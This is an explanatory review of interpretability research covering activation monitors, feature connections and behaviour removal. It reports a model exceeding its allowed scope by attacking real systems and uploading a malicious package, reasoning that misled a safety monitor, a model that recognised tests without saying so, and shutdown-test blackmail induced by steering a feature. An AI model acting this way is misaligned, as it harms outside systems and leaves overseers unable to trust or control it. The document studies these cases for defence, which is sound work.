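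The team's doubts about complete reverse engineering apply to weight-based methods too. Models compensate for parts that experimenters remove, and an agent's behaviour depends on many sampled steps and tool calls. The team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use as frontier models. It calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it by its results on tasks. The team also wants stronger justification for studying tiny models such as GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones. Applying that standard would give less weight to much of the evidence for parameter decomposition, including the princess study.

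*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that work on internals takes a lot of resources and is then compared with methods that don't use internals. Researchers keep the methods that score best on the chosen measure, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. This matters most for rare triggers. A method that reads weights might always do worse than other methods at suppressing a known behaviour and still find a trigger that nobody suspected. So far, though, the steering vector has improved a real audit, while finding triggers from weights remains a possibility.

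### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had started to describe model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

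The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Complete decomposition is no longer its main focus, but it still studies components and weights. Turner and colleagues published their study of interference weights in August 2026, and in May other Anthropic researchers used connections between features to study steering.

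One reason for the shift is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar decline in monitorability from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

A feature direction suits this task because checking it takes little compute. In a residual stream of 768 dimensions, a dot product with one direction needs 768 multiplications per token. A full QK attribution takes far more compute, because with 200 active features on each token and 1,000 earlier tokens, one head has 40 million feature-pair terms for every new token. However, once researchers know which pair matters, they can monitor that pair with little compute too.

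More elaborate tools can also take little compute to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented the J++ lens in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026). Like the earlier Jacobian lens, it reads concepts from intermediate layers using average Jacobians, which are matrices that describe how small changes at one point in the model affect a later point. The new version groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, leaving one linear map per layer. In the researchers' preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier lens.

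### Why did Claude Mythos 5 attack real systems?

When a deployed or tested model misbehaves, overseers have a different task, which is to find out why. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

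Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined whether the model really believed this, mainly using two interpretability tools that read activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation vector into a paragraph of text. The template lens measures how closely a vector resembles the average activation before a given word. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

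NLAs can make things up, and the template lens only scores single words, so Anthropic's researchers treated the results as meaningful only when both tools pointed to similar concepts. They put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting these. NLAs had already helped in a pre-release audit, where they revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter-style research review.

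The researchers got more direct evidence about causes by editing the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, then running the model again. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, so doubting that it was in a simulation wasn't enough to deter it. When they added an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet, it stopped trying to upload the package by the original route.

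Researchers who use reruns of this kind treat the whole model as the unit and explain its behaviour by what was in the text. Reruns can also reveal patterns that need a finer explanation. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came last in the text, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic's researchers suspect a "momentum effect", in which the model continues what it has already been doing.

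A feature direction could show whether a signal for "out of scope" still reaches the current token after those turns. If the signal doesn't, the reminder's attention score may have fallen with distance, other tokens may now score higher, or the current token may no longer produce a query that matches the reminder. Researchers would need feature pairs and positional kernels to tell these causes apart.

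Reading a model's internals could also help when its written reasoning misleads a monitor. Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read the models' reasoning and found that they would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that read only activations wouldn't see that written argument, though it could still fail if the model's internal state was equally biased.

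### What a feature is connected to

A feature direction can be active without affecting the model's answer. In preliminary work published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found two features that are active on "green" when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both features are most active in similar texts and directly raise the scores of similar words, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

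The connections to later features explain the difference. One feature connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers in computer code. The researchers rank these connections by the fixed weights between features, adjusted for how the two features are active together on real text. This adjustment lowers the rank of connections that are due to interference.

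To test the method, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which one. In the scores below, 0 means the right feature always came first, and a random order would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
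| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, Opus did little better than chance. With five candidates, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of 2.8, and 0.355 to 2.4. The improvement is modest and the sample is only 10 groups, but the result suggests that connections read from the weights contain information about a feature's effects that is missing from its activating texts.

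This matters when auditors look for the cause of a dangerous behaviour. The same researchers studied several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which the model learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. One feature led to later features for acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Strengthening only the first made the model blackmail the person. A monitor that watched one of the others could have flagged harmless discussion and missed the feature that could cause blackmail.

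Feature pairs can explain how a model withholds information. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended harm.

Key-side features for harm interacted with query-side features for refusal, which lowered attention to the correct answer. The researchers traced the query-side effect to one refusal feature, and weakening it restored accuracy to 93%. Intervening on one direction was enough, even though the explanation involves a pair, because the interaction is a product and is zero when either factor is zero. But weakening a refusal feature could also affect other behaviour that depends on it. Removing only its interaction with the harm features would be more targeted.

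### Removing a behaviour

The difference between removing a direction and removing a connection is clearest in a small example. Let d be a unit direction that makes a model agree with the user. Let a be active when the user says something true and b when the user says something false, with a and b at right angles. A matrix writes d in both cases:

W = d a^T + d b^T.

Removing everything that the matrix writes along d gives

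W' = (I − d d^T) W = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The model now loses this push to agree with true statements as well as false ones. Removing only the subcomponent d b^T leaves the matrix d a^T, which still makes the model agree with true statements.

Removing a direction can still be effective. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of refusal. If one direction controls whether a model refuses, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Directions can also guide training. In a project the team supervised, Casademunt and Juang removed subspaces for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. This can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

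Subcomponents could allow finer edits, but in the emoticon test, ordinary training with enough examples had fewer side effects. A decomposition might still help overseers check what else depends on the weights they plan to change.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't predict the behaviour in its four incidents. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Testing can't reveal how a model behaves in situations that nobody has thought to include.

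*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, gives one of the main aims of mechanistic interpretability as predicting how models will act in new situations. It estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on the approach.

An explanation can provide this kind of assurance only if it holds for a whole class of inputs, and no unit of explanation guarantees that. Explanations based on feature pairs missed the 1986 cutoff in the attention head that joins the pieces of years, VPD's parts can fail under harmful masks, and compact proofs work only for tiny models.

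Long tasks make the problem harder. Explaining a single prediction in the small princess model took a graph of 158 parts, and the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident contains 1,881 actions, each with its own reasoning. Investigators can't explain every token that way, but they could use reruns to find the few steps that determined the outcome and then apply finer methods to those steps.

Researchers can also use weights to decide what to test next. The hex-code connections in the green example implied that the feature should matter when someone asks for green as a number. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tried such a prompt, and suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).
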